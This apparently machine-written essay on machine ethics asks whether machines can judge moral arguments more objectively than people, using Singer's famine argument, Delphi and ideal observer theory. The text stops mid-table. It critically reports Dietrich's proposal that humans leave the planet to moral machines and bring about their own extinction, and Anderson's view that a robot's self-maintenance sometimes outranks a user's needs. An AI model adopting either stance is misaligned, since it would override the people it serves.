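# Can machines judge moral arguments more objectively than people, and what does fair deliberation require?

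## What does judging a moral argument involve, and which machines are meant?

Machine ethics is the field of computer science and philosophy that studies how machines could take account of right and wrong. Since the early 1990s, when the computer scientist James Gips wrote about how to build an ethical robot, some people in the field have held that machines might come to judge moral questions better than humans do. Others think the comparison makes no sense, or that moral argument has a value no machine's verdict could replace. The dispute is hard to settle partly because "judging" a moral argument covers several tasks that require different abilities, and "machine" has meant programs with very little in common.

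A moral argument is a set of premises, at least one of them moral, that someone offers as reasons for a moral conclusion. "People ought to keep their promises; Anna promised to visit her father; so Anna ought to visit her father" has one moral premise and one factual premise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and as sound if it is valid and its premises are in fact true. The entry gives an example that is valid even though its premises are false: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, and therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. A bad argument can also have a true conclusion, so finding a flaw in an argument does not refute its conclusion.

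Researchers who test AI systems also speak of the validity of a judgement, meaning whether the verdict is right or well supported. This sense of the word has nothing to do with logical form. A moral argument can be sound only if moral premises can be true, and some philosophers deny that they can.

### Singer's argument for famine relief

In November 1971 poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made refugees of at least nine million people from East Bengal, now Bangladesh. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, put the cost of keeping them alive for a year at £464 million and the aid from all sources so far at about £65 million. He argued that people in rich countries who spend money on things they do not need, when they could give it to famine relief, are doing something wrong, and not merely passing up a chance to be generous. One can write the argument out like this:

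1. It is bad when people suffer and die for want of food, shelter or medical care.
2. Anyone who can prevent something bad, without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, ought to prevent it.
3. By giving money to famine relief, people in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering and death.
4. They can give at least some money without giving up anything of comparable moral importance.
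5. They can prevent that suffering and death only by giving money.
6. Therefore, people in rich countries ought to give money to famine relief.

Singer also offers a weaker form of premise 2, which covers only very bad things and requires only sacrifices that have no moral significance.

### Four tasks

This list does not appear in Singer's essay, so someone has to reconstruct it. Singer states premises 1 and 2 more or less outright. A reader must infer premises 3 and 4 from what he writes about relief agencies and about clothes that people buy to look well-dressed. Singer comes close to premise 5 only late in the essay, when he discusses the objection that overseas aid is the responsibility of governments. Without premise 5 the argument has a gap, because a reader could accept everything else and do her duty by lobbying her member of parliament. But premise 5 as worded is probably false,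 since lobbying sometimes works. A more charitable wording would be that no other means would work as well, but the argument would then need another moral premise, that people ought to take the best means open to them. Reconstructing an argument therefore involves choices that can make it stronger or weaker than the author's version.

Arguments usually leave some premises unstated. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) built a program to reconstruct 3,175 arguments from debating handbooks, a debate website, a newspaper column and large language models (LLMs, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text). The reconstructed arguments had about eight premises on average, and 41% of the premises were implicit. In the four human-written sources, the share ranged from 42% to 52%. These figures depend on how the program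 identifies missing premises. LLMs can also add too many premises. The recovery step in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) may add trivial or self-evident statements, which then need filtering.

Checking the inference means finding out whether the conclusion follows from the premises, whatever one thinks of them. Computers have long been good at this, provided that someone first puts the argument into a formal language. One example is an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who tried to derive universal rights from what anyone who acts must accept. He argued that if I act for some purpose, I count that purpose as good. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose, so I must regard them as necessary goods and claim a right to them. I must also grant the same right to everyone else who acts for purposes. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason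 with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) encodes this argument in Isabelle, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic. A standard laptop can verify the whole proof in under a second.

Before that, the two researchers had to add premises Gewirth had not stated, including an account of what it is to interfere with someone, because the proof would not go through as he had left it. They also had to amend the principle that "ought" implies "can" to say that if I ought to do something, I also ought to be able to do it. They write that they do not aim to defend Gewirth's theory, and the proof does not do so. It shows that anyone who accepts the axioms must accept the conclusion. A critic who denies that my needing something for my purposes creates any obligation will reject one of the axioms, and the proof gives her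 no reason to change her mind.

Ryu and colleagues' experiment shows that a program can produce valid inferences without faithfully reconstructing the original argument. They used a solver to test whether each reconstruction was logically valid and an LLM to judge whether it was faithful to the original text. The LLM agreed with human evaluators 89.5% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with a plain request and its highest reasoning setting, gave valid reconstructions in 80.8% of cases. An older program, written for comments by reviewers of AI conference papers, scored 100% because it kept revising until its reconstruction passed the solver's test. Each was then compared with the researchers' new program on faithfulness. Excluding ties, the older program won only 21.4% of its comparisons, while GPT-5.2 won 48.8%. The older program tended to recast arguments from examples as strict deductions that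 nobody had put forward.

One can make any argument valid by adding the premise "if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true", and Ryu and colleagues do this deliberately for arguments that were never deductive. Singer's argument would become "People are starving. If people are starving, the rich ought to give. So the rich ought to give." A solver would classify this as valid, but everything that anyone disputes is in the second premise.

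Premises 3 and 5 are factual, and premise 4 is partly so, since weighing the giver's sacrifice requires knowing what it would be. Singer held that trained observers could direct aid to a refugee in Bengal almost as effectively as a donor could get it to someone on her own block. That claim was about relief work in 1971, and it needs new evidence for a different charity in a different year. A theorem prover can't check such claims, because it derives the conclusion from a false figure just as it does from a true one. An LLM can draw on its training data or search for more evidence, though it may repeat an outdated figure without any caveat.

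The remaining task is to weigh the moral premises. Hardly anyone disputes that death by starvation is bad, and Singer does not argue for it. People disagree about the duty in premise 2. Singer supports this duty with an example. If I walk past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning, I ought to wade in, although my clothes will get muddy. The principle implies, he says, that neither the victim's distance nor the number of other people who could help reduces my duty. He concedes that our lives and our society would change fundamentally if we acted on it. Someone may agree about the pond but reject the principle because of that consequence. Logic alone cannot settle whether they are right, because that requires weighing the intuitive force of the pond case against people's claim to live their own lives.

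De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) ran into the same limit in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They used an LLM to extract moral dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, and a logic solver to confirm that each was a real conflict, meaning that a person in that situation could fulfil either duty but not both. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. They point out that this check doesn't show how the conflict should be resolved. Their encoding treats every duty as absolute, so it cannot express that preventing serious harm outweighs keeping a promise. They suggest that weighted constraints could make such orderings explicit. That seems right, but somebody would still have to choose the weights.

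### Three kinds of machine

The oldest kind is a program that applies written moral rules. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 48 "ethical machines" and separated rule-based systems, which engineers often call "top-down", from those that learn from data. In *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022), a theorem prover applies a formal version of Kant's test of whether everyone could act on a given rule, and derives that lying is prohibited. The programmer supplied the definition of lying and the assumption about the convention of trust that the proof relies on. Anyone with the training can inspect each step of such a system, but people must write the rules and describe the case in the program's terms. A program with premise 2 among its rules would derive that we should give to famine relief, while one with a rule that we need only refrain from harming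 others would derive that we may keep the money. The theory behind written rules is also not always clear. When two philosophers and a computer scientist classified the surveyed systems by ethical theory, they still could not agree on four of the papers after several rounds.

Models trained on people's moral verdicts need no premises. Their makers collect short descriptions of actions, together with people's judgements of them ("wrong", "acceptable"), and train a model to predict the judgements for new descriptions. Delphi is the best-known example. Such a model can be useful for finding the common verdict, although De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues note that tests that ask only for labels let models exploit surface cues in the wording. It is poorly suited to judging Singer's argument. It would presumably label giving to famine relief as generous but optional, which is the opinion Singer argues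 against. He grants that people do not ordinarily judge as he says they should, but replies that this has no bearing on whether his conclusion stands. Some systems combine rules with learning. METHAD, an advisory program for medical ethics, is a machine-learning model built around four written principles (doing good, avoiding harm, respecting the patient's autonomy, and justice), in which the features of a medical case are nodes joined by causal links.

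LLMs that argue in prose are the newest kind, and the kind most people now have in mind. After training on text, they are usually trained further on human or machine feedback about their answers. A user can give an LLM Singer's essay and ask for all four tasks at once, with no formal language or list of rules. The reply will mix a reconstruction, an inference, some imperfectly recalled facts and a moral weighing in continuous prose, and its fluency may hide a failure at any of them. Researchers can separate the tasks again by combining an LLM with other tools, as Ryu and colleagues did when they used an LLM for reconstruction and a solver for checking. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (Moor, 2009), which predates LLMs, proposed testing a machine's ethical competence by asking it to justify its decisions, because people disagree too often about the decisions themselves. That test is now very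 easy to run on LLMs, but it may also be too easy for them to pass.

### Three roles

One can accept a machine in one role and refuse it in another. An adviser serves a single person, who is free to ignore it. Philosophers have described a narrow version, the artificial moral adviser, software that tells a person which option best fits moral criteria she has supplied. It will recommend giving if she accepts Singer's principle, but not if she thinks her own town comes first. But according to *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025), people tend to credit LLMs with moral expertise and increasingly turn to them for moral advice, without necessarily supplying any criteria.

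A judge between arguers compares what two or more sides have said. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues put a model in this role during training. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight competing arguments and compared all 28 pairs, each in both orders, for logic, rhetoric, dialectic and overall quality. If its preference changed with the order, they counted the pair as a tie. Such a judge might find that Singer argued better than his opponent without deciding whether anyone ought to send money.

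A machine that acts as a ruler issues verdicts that bind people whether or not they asked for them. In Singer's case, that could mean a compulsory levy for famine relief at a rate set by the machine. When such rules or verdicts are imposed from above on people who had no part in making them, the arrangement is automated moral governance. Correct verdicts are not enough to justify this arrangement. Moor distinguishes whether a decision-maker is competent from whether it is appropriate to let it decide. A robot might be perfectly competent to choose a person's next meal, but she might justifiably prefer to choose for herself. Moor allows exceptions, such as disaster relief. He considers the human relief effort after Hurricane Katrina dangerously incompetent, and he thinks a machine might in future distribute aid more fairly, including deciding whom to help first.

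## What would make a moral judgement objective?

Anyone who hopes a machine would distribute disaster relief more fairly than people do, or weigh Singer's argument more objectively, has to explain what "objectively" means. The word has at least five senses in this debate, and a judge may be objective in one sense but not in another.

### Five senses

A moral judgement may be objective in the sense that it is true whatever anyone thinks or feels about it. If the duty to give to famine relief is objective in this sense, it would hold even if nobody had ever believed in it. Philosophers call such truths stance-independent. This kind of objectivity belongs to the subject matter and not to the judge, so engineers cannot build it into a machine.

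Objectivity can also mean impartiality between persons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) gives the philosopher Bernard Gert's definition, on which a person is impartial in a certain respect towards a certain group if her actions in that respect do not depend on which members of the group gain or lose by them. We always have to specify the respect and the group, because a professor may be impartial between job candidates and still prefer her own children to other people's. A machine can be designed to be impartial in this sense, and a coin toss already is, but an impartial procedure can still wrong someone. In the encyclopedia's example, a father who has promised an heirloom to his son Phil wrongs him by tossing a coin to decide whether Phil or his brother Bill gets it, even though the toss is perfectly impartial between the brothers.

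A judge is invariant if it gives the same verdict when only morally irrelevant features of a case change, such as the wording or the order in which the two sides speak. Designers can guarantee only some of these invariances.

People also call a judgement objective when competent judges agree on it, as surveyors agree on the height of a hill. A designer can aim for such agreement by training a model to reproduce people's verdicts. Copies of a single model may also agree with one another, but that agreement means little because they all share the same mistakes.

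A judgement may be objective because it was reached through an open procedure. A court's ruling is objective in this sense if the judges heard both sides, gave reasons and allowed for an appeal. Developers can publish a machine's rules and keep a record of its decisions, but an open procedure also requires people with the right to object and people with a duty to answer them. Developers can't program those rights and duties, so a machine can't have an open procedure by itself, though an institution that uses it can.

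### Invariance and its limits

Invariance is the easiest of the five to define exactly. Let x be the description of a case, J(x) the verdict that a judge J gives on it, and g a change to the description. J is invariant under g if

J(g(x)) = J(x)

for every case x. If g replaces "muddy" with "dirty" in Singer's story of the drowning child, an invariant judge gives the same verdict before and after.

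Designers can sometimes force this to hold. Suppose that J compares two arguments and g swaps their order. If the designer runs J on both orders and counts a changed preference as a tie, as De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues did, the combined judge is invariant under the swap whatever J does, because swapping the arguments beforehand only reverses the order in which J receives the same two versions. This method works for any finite set of changes that is closed, meaning that doing two of them in a row, or undoing one, never leads outside the set. The possible paraphrases of a story do not form such a set, so a designer can only try a sample.

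The wording of a case can't directly affect a program with written rules, because the program receives only features that a person has entered, though the wording may have influenced that person. LLMs process the wording itself. According to *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), neither their training on text nor the training that follows gives any "architectural guarantee" that they will separate morally relevant information from the rest. Whether they do has to be tested. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five families of models gave matching verdicts on at least nine of ten paraphrased pairs, though ten pairs is a very small sample. LLMs can also give different answers to an identical question, so *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) measured how consistent each model's verdicts were on unaltered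 text before attributing changed verdicts to altered text.

Yet a perfectly invariant judge may be worthless. A judge that calls everything permissible, so that J(x) = "permissible" for every x, satisfies the equation for every g, including the change that turns rescuing a child into drowning one. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a parallel example from criminal law, in which a court jails every accused person for a year, guilty or innocent. The court gives them all equal treatment but does not treat them as equals. A good judge must also change its verdict when something morally relevant changes. To test for that, someone has to decide in advance which changes should make a difference, and that requires moral judgements. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues make a similar distinction among their own tests. They classify order reversals as a measure of consistency, and they classify resisting the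 user's framing of a case and picking the accepted moral of a fable as measures of validity.

Deciding which changes are irrelevant is also a moral question. Suppose g moves the starving person from next door to Bengal. Singer thinks this should make no difference to the verdict, and some of his critics think it should. Or suppose g turns a stranger into the judge's mother. William Godwin, an eighteenth-century philosopher, imagined a fire from which one can save either an archbishop whose writings benefit thousands or a chambermaid. He held that one ought to save the archbishop even if the chambermaid is one's own mother. Most people think parents and children owe each other more than that. A designer who makes a machine invariant under changes of kinship has taken Godwin's side. The word "bias" obscures this kind of choice because, as the encyclopedia points out, calling an influence a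 bias already implies that a judge is right to exclude it.

Small changes cause a further difficulty, because they add up. If J is invariant under g, it is also invariant under g done twice, or a hundred thousand times. If g raises the cost of saving a life by one pound, a judge that is invariant under g must give the same verdict whether a rescue costs the price of cleaning a pair of muddy trousers or everything the rescuer owns. A judge that takes cost seriously therefore needs a threshold somewhere, and at that threshold one more pound will flip its verdict. The flip isn't necessarily a mistake, even though it seems absurd for a verdict to depend on a single pound.

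### Firth's ideal observer

Several of these senses meet in the ideal observer, an imagined judge whose reactions are said to fix what is right. Adam Smith and David Hume had similar ideas in the eighteenth century, but the best-known modern version comes from Roderick Firth's "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952). On Firth's analysis, to call an act right means roughly that any ideal observer would react to it with a certain kind of approval. He gives the observer six features:

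1. The observer knows every non-moral fact.
2. He can imagine everything involved as vividly as if he perceived it, including what the act means for each person it affects.
3. He has no particular interests of his own.
4. He is dispassionate.
5. He is consistent, always reacting to the same act in the same way.
6. He is normal in all other respects.

Firth limits the observer's knowledge to non-moral facts to avoid circularity. If the observer also knew which acts were right, Firth would be defining a right act as one that someone who already knows it is right would approve of.

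Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, quotes a list of the merits of ideal observer theory by the philosopher Richard Brandt. One merit is that the theory explains why we take advice from knowledgeable and impartial people, and why we give up our own earlier opinions when we think they came from self-interest, inconsistency or ignorance. The theory also allows moral opinions to be correct or incorrect without requiring moral facts that are independent of anyone's responses.

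Critics have objected to nearly every feature of the ideal observer. An observer with no interests or emotions seems indifferent, and it is not obvious why an indifferent being's reactions should decide how we ought to live. One can add compassion and wisdom, but someone who isn't wise has no idea what a wise observer would choose. At the extreme, the observer is defined as whoever always judges correctly. This makes the definition circular, which Firth tried to avoid. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that an observer loyal to a country could hardly guide people who don't share that allegiance, while one above all loyalties may be too remote from human life to guide anyone.

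Another complaint is that we could never find out what the observer thinks. Firth wrote that any plausible account of him would be "a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, also objects that we have no clear reason to follow a being so far from human sensibilities. Kawall has a good answer to the worry about access. We can predict how an ideal observer will react without being omniscient, just as we can predict how a bat will react without navigating by echo. We need only be reliable, and in a case of torture we can be fairly sure. Kawall adds that the theory describes what makes acts right and does not tell people to imitate the observer when they deliberate. They can use whatever corrects their errors, such as talking to others, who may notice prejudices they can't see in themselves.

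A more serious problem is that two ideal observers might disagree. Suppose both know everything about famine and vividly imagine the hunger and the givers' sacrifice. One approves of Singer's demanding principle, while the other thinks it leaves people too little room to live their own lives. The six features don't obviously rule this out, since two normal people can differ in temperament. If being right requires the approval of every ideal observer, then neither Singer's principle nor its denial counts as right. Taliaferro (2005) reports in *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics* that Thomas Carson developed a version of the theory that accepts such disagreement. Taliaferro himself has argued that there is no reason to expect it. Ben-Moshe quotes Carson's conclusion that, if ideal observers would agree on only some issues, the truth lies between extreme objectivism and extreme relativism.

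A machine that feels nothing would most resemble Firth's ideal observer in being dispassionate, but this is the weakest part of the theory because it makes the observer look indifferent. A machine could also come closer to the observer's knowledge than any person does, though it would still be far from omniscient. It would lack the last feature, normality, since Firth presumably meant a normal human being. And if ideal observers could disagree about Singer, two machines that both met the specification could disagree as well, with no further test to choose between them.

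### Better by what standard?

van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, press a more basic objection to the claim that machines could judge better than people. One can set it out in four steps:

1. A machine judges moral questions better than people only if its verdicts come closer to some standard of moral truth.
2. We can justifiably say that it does so only if we know what that standard is.
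3. We do not know, because every account of how people come to know moral truths faces serious philosophical objections.
4. Therefore, we cannot justifiably say that any machine judges moral questions better than people.

They add that if a machine discovered a moral truth nobody had known, we would have to accept on faith that it was right. They also argue that consistency in machines is a public good only if we know the moral truths in advance. An autonomous car that always drives off a cliff with its one passenger to save five people in another car would be consistent, but people would still disagree about whether it did the right thing. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), which sets out to build a moral agent, also accepts the third step, conceding that no ethical theory is widely enough accepted for engineers simply to implement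 it.

A natural reply is that we can recognise some errors without having the standard. Suppose a judge declares Singer's argument better than a critic's, then reverses its verdict when it hears them in the opposite order. The arguments are the same, so at least one of the verdicts is wrong, even if we don't know which.

We can calculate a minimum error rate for a judge from its inconsistencies, without a theory of ethics. Suppose we show the judge many pairs of descriptions, each pair describing the same case in two different ways, and it must answer either "permissible" or "wrong" to each description. Assume that exactly one of these answers is correct in each case. If the judge contradicts itself on a share f of the pairs, each of those pairs contains exactly one error. In every other pair, both answers are right or both are wrong. The judge's overall error rate must therefore lie between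 f/2 and 1 − f/2. For example, a judge that contradicts itself on 40% of the pairs is wrong at least 20% of the time.

The same calculation limits what the reply can establish. The judge that contradicts itself on 40% of pairs has an error rate between 20% and 80%, while a judge that never contradicts itself could have any error rate from 0% to 100%. The consistent judge may be the worse of the two, for example because it calls everything permissible. So the reply refutes the claim that we can't identify moral errors at all without a known standard, but it does not show that a machine with fewer contradictions judges better than a person with more.

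The reply also assumes that word order is irrelevant, which is itself a judgement about what matters. But utilitarians, Kantians and believers in natural law all share that assumption, so accepting it doesn't require choosing between their theories. (The order of events can matter, such as which of two promises someone made first.) Van Wynsberghe and Robbins mention that society restrains people from killing and from harming innocent people for fun, and they do not treat those restraints as guesswork. If we know that much, we have part of a standard against which to check a machine. Their third step therefore looks too strong. Every theory of moral knowledge faces objections, but that doesn't mean we know nothing about morality, any more than puzzles about perception mean that we can't see. They are right about cases like the cliff, in which the disputed part of morality decides the outcome,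 and those tend to be the cases for which people would most want a superior judge.

Some machine ethicists avoid the problem by adopting a less demanding definition of moral reasoning. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), one contributor objects that van Wynsberghe and Robbins define artificial moral agents too narrowly. He suggests that, for the purpose of building machines, "moral reasoning" can mean the ability to choose between options within constraints that people generally regard as moral. A machine can certainly be better than a person at staying within given constraints, but the standard is then what people generally regard as moral rather than moral truth.

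### What follows from different views of moral truth

The force of the missing-standard objection depends on what, if anything, makes moral judgements true. Moral realists hold that some are true independently of anyone's attitudes. On their view, the claim that machines could judge better makes sense and might be true, but it is hard to verify. A machine with better moral judgement than ours might look to us exactly like one that had gone wrong, unless it could give reasons we could follow. Some realists may also accept what van Wynsberghe and Robbins call moral scepticism, the view that people cannot know the moral truths. In that case the claim is still meaningful, but no one can confirm it.

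For constructivists, moral truths depend on what people would accept, or how they would respond, under suitable conditions. Ben-Moshe's modest version of the ideal observer theory is constructivist in this sense. Following Adam Smith, he argues that people judge one another and learn to see themselves through others' eyes. They notice that actual spectators are often ill-informed or have a stake in the matter, so they imagine a spectator who is neither ill-informed nor biased by such a stake. At first, this imagined spectator applies a society's own standards fairly. In a society of slaveholders, however, such a spectator might count only the slaveholders among the people concerned. Ben-Moshe therefore adds a universal spectator, who considers everyone the act affects.

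On this view, a machine judges better if it predicts more reliably how people would respond under the right conditions, and those conditions could serve as a standard for checking it. The hard part is defining them. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* observes that theories of this family usually give weight to only some of our actual responses, and a critic can always ask why those responses should count more than others. If the conditions require the people concerned to take part, predicting their responses cannot replace their participation.

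A relativist thinks that moral judgements are true only relative to the standards of a person or a society. On this view, a machine may judge better than a person by that person's own standards, because it remembers all their principles and applies them without slips. Philosophers have this service in mind for an artificial moral adviser. But the machine can't judge better for everyone unless everyone's standards agree. Kölbel's *Faultless disagreement* gives an example from taste, in which Bob thinks that Grace Kelly was prettier than Mai Zetterling, Paul thinks that she wasn't, and neither need be mistaken. Kölbel adds that some disagreements about taste do arise from one side's error, such as forgetting something. A relativist about morality can likewise welcome a machine that corrects errors of memory or fact, but deny that it could settle the disagreements that remain.

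Error theorists hold that moral judgements claim to describe moral facts and that there are no such facts. If they are right, no machine could come closer to moral truth than people do. The theory also doesn't support a judge who calls everything permissible, at least if calling an act permissible is itself a moral claim. *Ethics Without Errors* discusses the "Now What?" problem, the question of what we should do with moral talk if error theory is true. If we should keep it because it is useful, a machine's moral talk might still be more useful than people's. That would depend on its consequences, and people would have to decide which consequences they wanted.

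### Delphi and the authority of the crowd

Moral truth is in dispute, but agreement can be measured, so agreement looks like an attractive substitute. Delphi was an attempt to build a machine on it. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a language model on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, compiled from earlier datasets. Unlike the judge that permits everything, Delphi distinguished between cases. It called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. On unseen examples, it gave the correct judgement 92.8% of the time, against 60.2% for GPT-3, a leading general-purpose LLM of the period. The public demonstration drew over four million queries.

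"Correct" here means that Delphi's answer matched the crowd's. Jiang and colleagues called the system descriptive, meaning that it models what people judge to be right, not what is right. They took their framework from the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed starting from the moral opinions of many people and later added that theory must sometimes overrule those opinions. Delphi uses people's opinions but mostly leaves out the theory that would correct them.

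Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, criticised the project on several grounds. Some of the verdicts weren't moral ones. Delphi's verdict that it is bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy, for example, is health advice. The judgements also came from a narrow group of workers on an online labour platform, who overwhelmingly identified as white and American wherever the datasets gave details. Better data could in principle fix both problems. Talat and colleagues' main complaint is that no data could turn a description into a verdict. A survey measures what a population thinks of an act, but Delphi's output "It's wrong" is a prescription, whatever its makers call it. An output such as "most of the people we asked thought this wrong" would have been more accurate but carried much less authority.

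Talat and colleagues also reject the idea that averaging verdicts brings us nearer to the right one. In a famous contest, visitors guessed the weight of an ox, and the mean of their guesses came very close to the actual weight. Talat and colleagues call it a category error to treat morality the same way, because moral questions have no single answer that anyone can check. A moral realist will not accept that reason but can still accept the conclusion, because averaging helps only when individual errors cancel out, and a prejudice that most people share does not. In their example, hostility to Roma people is widespread in Europe, and in some areas most of the population holds anti-Roma views, so a model trained on verdicts collected there could learn to endorse discrimination.

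Talat and colleagues say that such discrimination is unethical, however many people favour it. They must therefore be relying on something other than agreement, which raises the question of whether they have a standard any more than Jiang and colleagues did. They answer that ethics is a continuing debate, in which people challenge accepted norms and sometimes overturn them, as they did with slavery. Debate gives no guarantee either, since a prejudiced majority can argue for years and stay prejudiced. But it lets people harmed by a norm object to it, and those who hear them may change their minds. With Delphi, the workers had no control over how the model used their verdicts, and someone it judged unfairly would have had nobody to argue with.

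## Why have people argued that machines would judge better?

The hope that a machine might judge better than the crowd predates Delphi. In *Towards the Ethical Robot*, first presented at a workshop in 1991, James Gips asked what instructions a robot should follow once it can move about freely. He rejected the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws, which forbid robots to harm people and require them to obey, because he saw them as laws for slaves. Gips wanted robots to behave more like ethical equals, so he went through the main ethical theories and asked which a programmer could use.

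Later writers quote a passage from Gips's discussion of utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The theory applies at every moment, so someone about to eat in a restaurant has to ask whether the money would do more good feeding starving children in Ethiopia, much as Singer's readers have to ask about their new clothes. Critics complained that nobody could live like that. Gips agreed that few people live "flawlessly as moral saints", and added, "But a robot could." A government or a wealthy philanthropist could build thousands of these robots to help people.

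He raised doubts in the same paragraph, asking whether we would like the consequences and recalling the proverb that the road to hell is paved with good intentions. He then suggested that a robot able to reason ethically might serve best as an adviser, telling people which action would be best and why.

Gips's remark is about conduct. A saint may hold the same moral opinions as her neighbours and differ only in acting on them, which would be easy for a robot because it would not have to give up food it needs. Gips does not claim in this passage that a robot would be better at working out what is right. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins nevertheless quote it as an example of the view that robots could be superior moral reasoners, a view that other people argue for explicitly.

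### The argument from human bias

The philosopher Eric Dietrich made the harshest version of this argument. In a 2001 article that van Wynsberghe and Robbins quote, he wrote that people are genetically hardwired to be immoral and proposed that they leave the planet to machines that, "although not perfect angels, will nevertheless be a vast improvement over us". In *Homo Sapiens 2.0* (2011), Dietrich acknowledges that people make sacrifices and act heroically, but holds that their depravity more than outweighs this. He writes that people do become more moral, but can't become moral enough for all life on Earth to flourish. In *After the Humans are Gone*, he argues that the best thing we could do for ourselves and the rest of life is to develop intelligent machines and then bring about our own extinction.

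In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson agree with him that people evolved to favour themselves and their own groups, and that engineers can design machines without this bias. But they want such machines to be role models for people, not to replace them. Another contributor, Alejandro Rosas, thinks that people's moral failures, including failures of reasoning, come from conceit, nepotism and group loyalty, not from ignorance of moral norms. He imagines a machine with what Kant called a holy will, which follows the moral law without any temptation to break it.

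The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues more narrowly that robot soldiers would not rape or pillage, and that engineers could program them to obey the laws of war. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, describe his design, which treats those laws as constraints on what the robot may do. A further module can tighten the constraints based on the results of the robot's actions. Arkin's argument avoids much of the dispute about moral truth, because we can compare how often robots and soldiers break the laws of war without settling which ethical theory is correct. The critics whom Formosa and Ryan cite doubt that a robot could get accurate information about who is a combatant, and they think that letting machines kill people disrespects the enemy's humanity.

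The general argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Self-interest, group loyalty, emotion and fatigue distort people's moral judgements.
2. Engineers can build a machine that is free of these influences.
3. Nothing as bad will take their place.
4. Therefore, the machine's moral judgements would be better than people's.

We need experiments to measure how strongly these influences affect people and to find out what flaws machines have instead. But the argument also has problems that experiments can't resolve.

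Premise 1 lumps together different kinds of influence. Nobody thinks that a doctor's verdict about a patient should depend on how long she has been on duty. Group loyalty is more controversial, since anyone who calls a mother's preference for her own child a distortion sides with Godwin about the fire. The appeal to evolution doesn't settle the matter because, as Rosas himself says, natural selection also gave people the dispositions that let them cooperate. If having evolved were enough to discredit a disposition, it would discredit fairness as well as nepotism.

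Dietrich's version may also undermine itself. If people were so corrupt that they couldn't tell right from wrong, we would have no reason to trust Dietrich's judgement that machines would be an improvement. Rosas's version avoids this problem. People often know what they ought to do but talk themselves out of it when it conflicts with their interests. A programmer who has nothing at stake can write the norm down in advance, much as someone going to a party may hand over her car keys before she starts drinking. The machine would then apply norms that people already know, and apply them more faithfully than they do. But this argument gives us no reason to expect better answers from the machine where people don't know what the norm should be.

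Premise 2 is plausible if it means that a machine can lack the motives that distort people's judgment. A program has no family and never gets tired. But it can still show the effects of a motive it lacks, for example if it was trained on prejudiced verdicts. In an interview, *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson says that systems built by deep learning, the method behind LLMs, learn from data that nobody has vetted and that their workings are opaque, so he finds it difficult to see how anyone could guarantee that they will behave ethically. The Andersons, two of the argument's main advocates, therefore do not extend it to the kind of machine that most people now have in mind.

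Designers may also build something like self-interest back into machines. Michael Anderson thinks a robot has a duty to maintain itself, because otherwise it can't help its user. This duty should sometimes come before the user's less pressing needs, though not when she is in serious danger. Someone has to decide how much the robot's upkeep counts, even though maintaining itself for this reason isn't selfish.

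Premise 3 is the hardest to defend. Machines have weaknesses that people lack. Alan Winfield, another contributor to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, reports that he and a colleague turned an ethical robot into a competitive or aggressive one by altering less than one line of code. Machines' mistakes may also be distributed differently from people's. Suppose a hundred doctors each misjudge one case in ten, more or less at random, depending on how tired they are. They all adopt a program that misjudges only one case in twenty, but always misjudges the same kind of patient. The program halves the number of errors, but those patients now get the wrong verdict every time and asking another doctor won't help, so deciding whether the program is an improvement requires a moral judgment.

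Whether the conclusion follows from the three premises depends on what premise 3 means. If it means only that no new bias appears, the argument is invalid, because a coin toss also meets that condition and shows no moral judgement. The conclusion does follow if premise 3 means that the machine has no other defect as serious as the ones it lacks, but the premise then contains nearly everything in dispute. To know that it is true, we would have to know that the machine understands the cases it judges and weighs the right considerations in the right way. That would require at least part of the standard that van Wynsberghe and Robbins say is missing.

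### Who chooses the weights?

A machine without any of the four influences would still need something to judge by. Gips thought that theories that judge acts by their consequences might at first seem the easiest to program. A robot following such a theory has to describe its situation, list the actions open to it, predict what each would lead to, and evaluate the results. He regards only the evaluation as the ethical part, and he gives its general form as

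∑ wᵢpᵢ

where pᵢ measures how well person i fares and wᵢ is the weight that person receives. The robot works out the total for each action and picks the highest. For an egoist, his own weight is 1 and everyone else's is 0. An altruist gives himself 0 and everyone else a positive weight. Classical utilitarians weight everyone equally. Someone worried about justice might give more weight to people who are worse off, and Gips suspects that most of us give more to people we know.

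Suppose that a robot must choose between two options that affect three people:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total with equal weights | Total with person 3's weight tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
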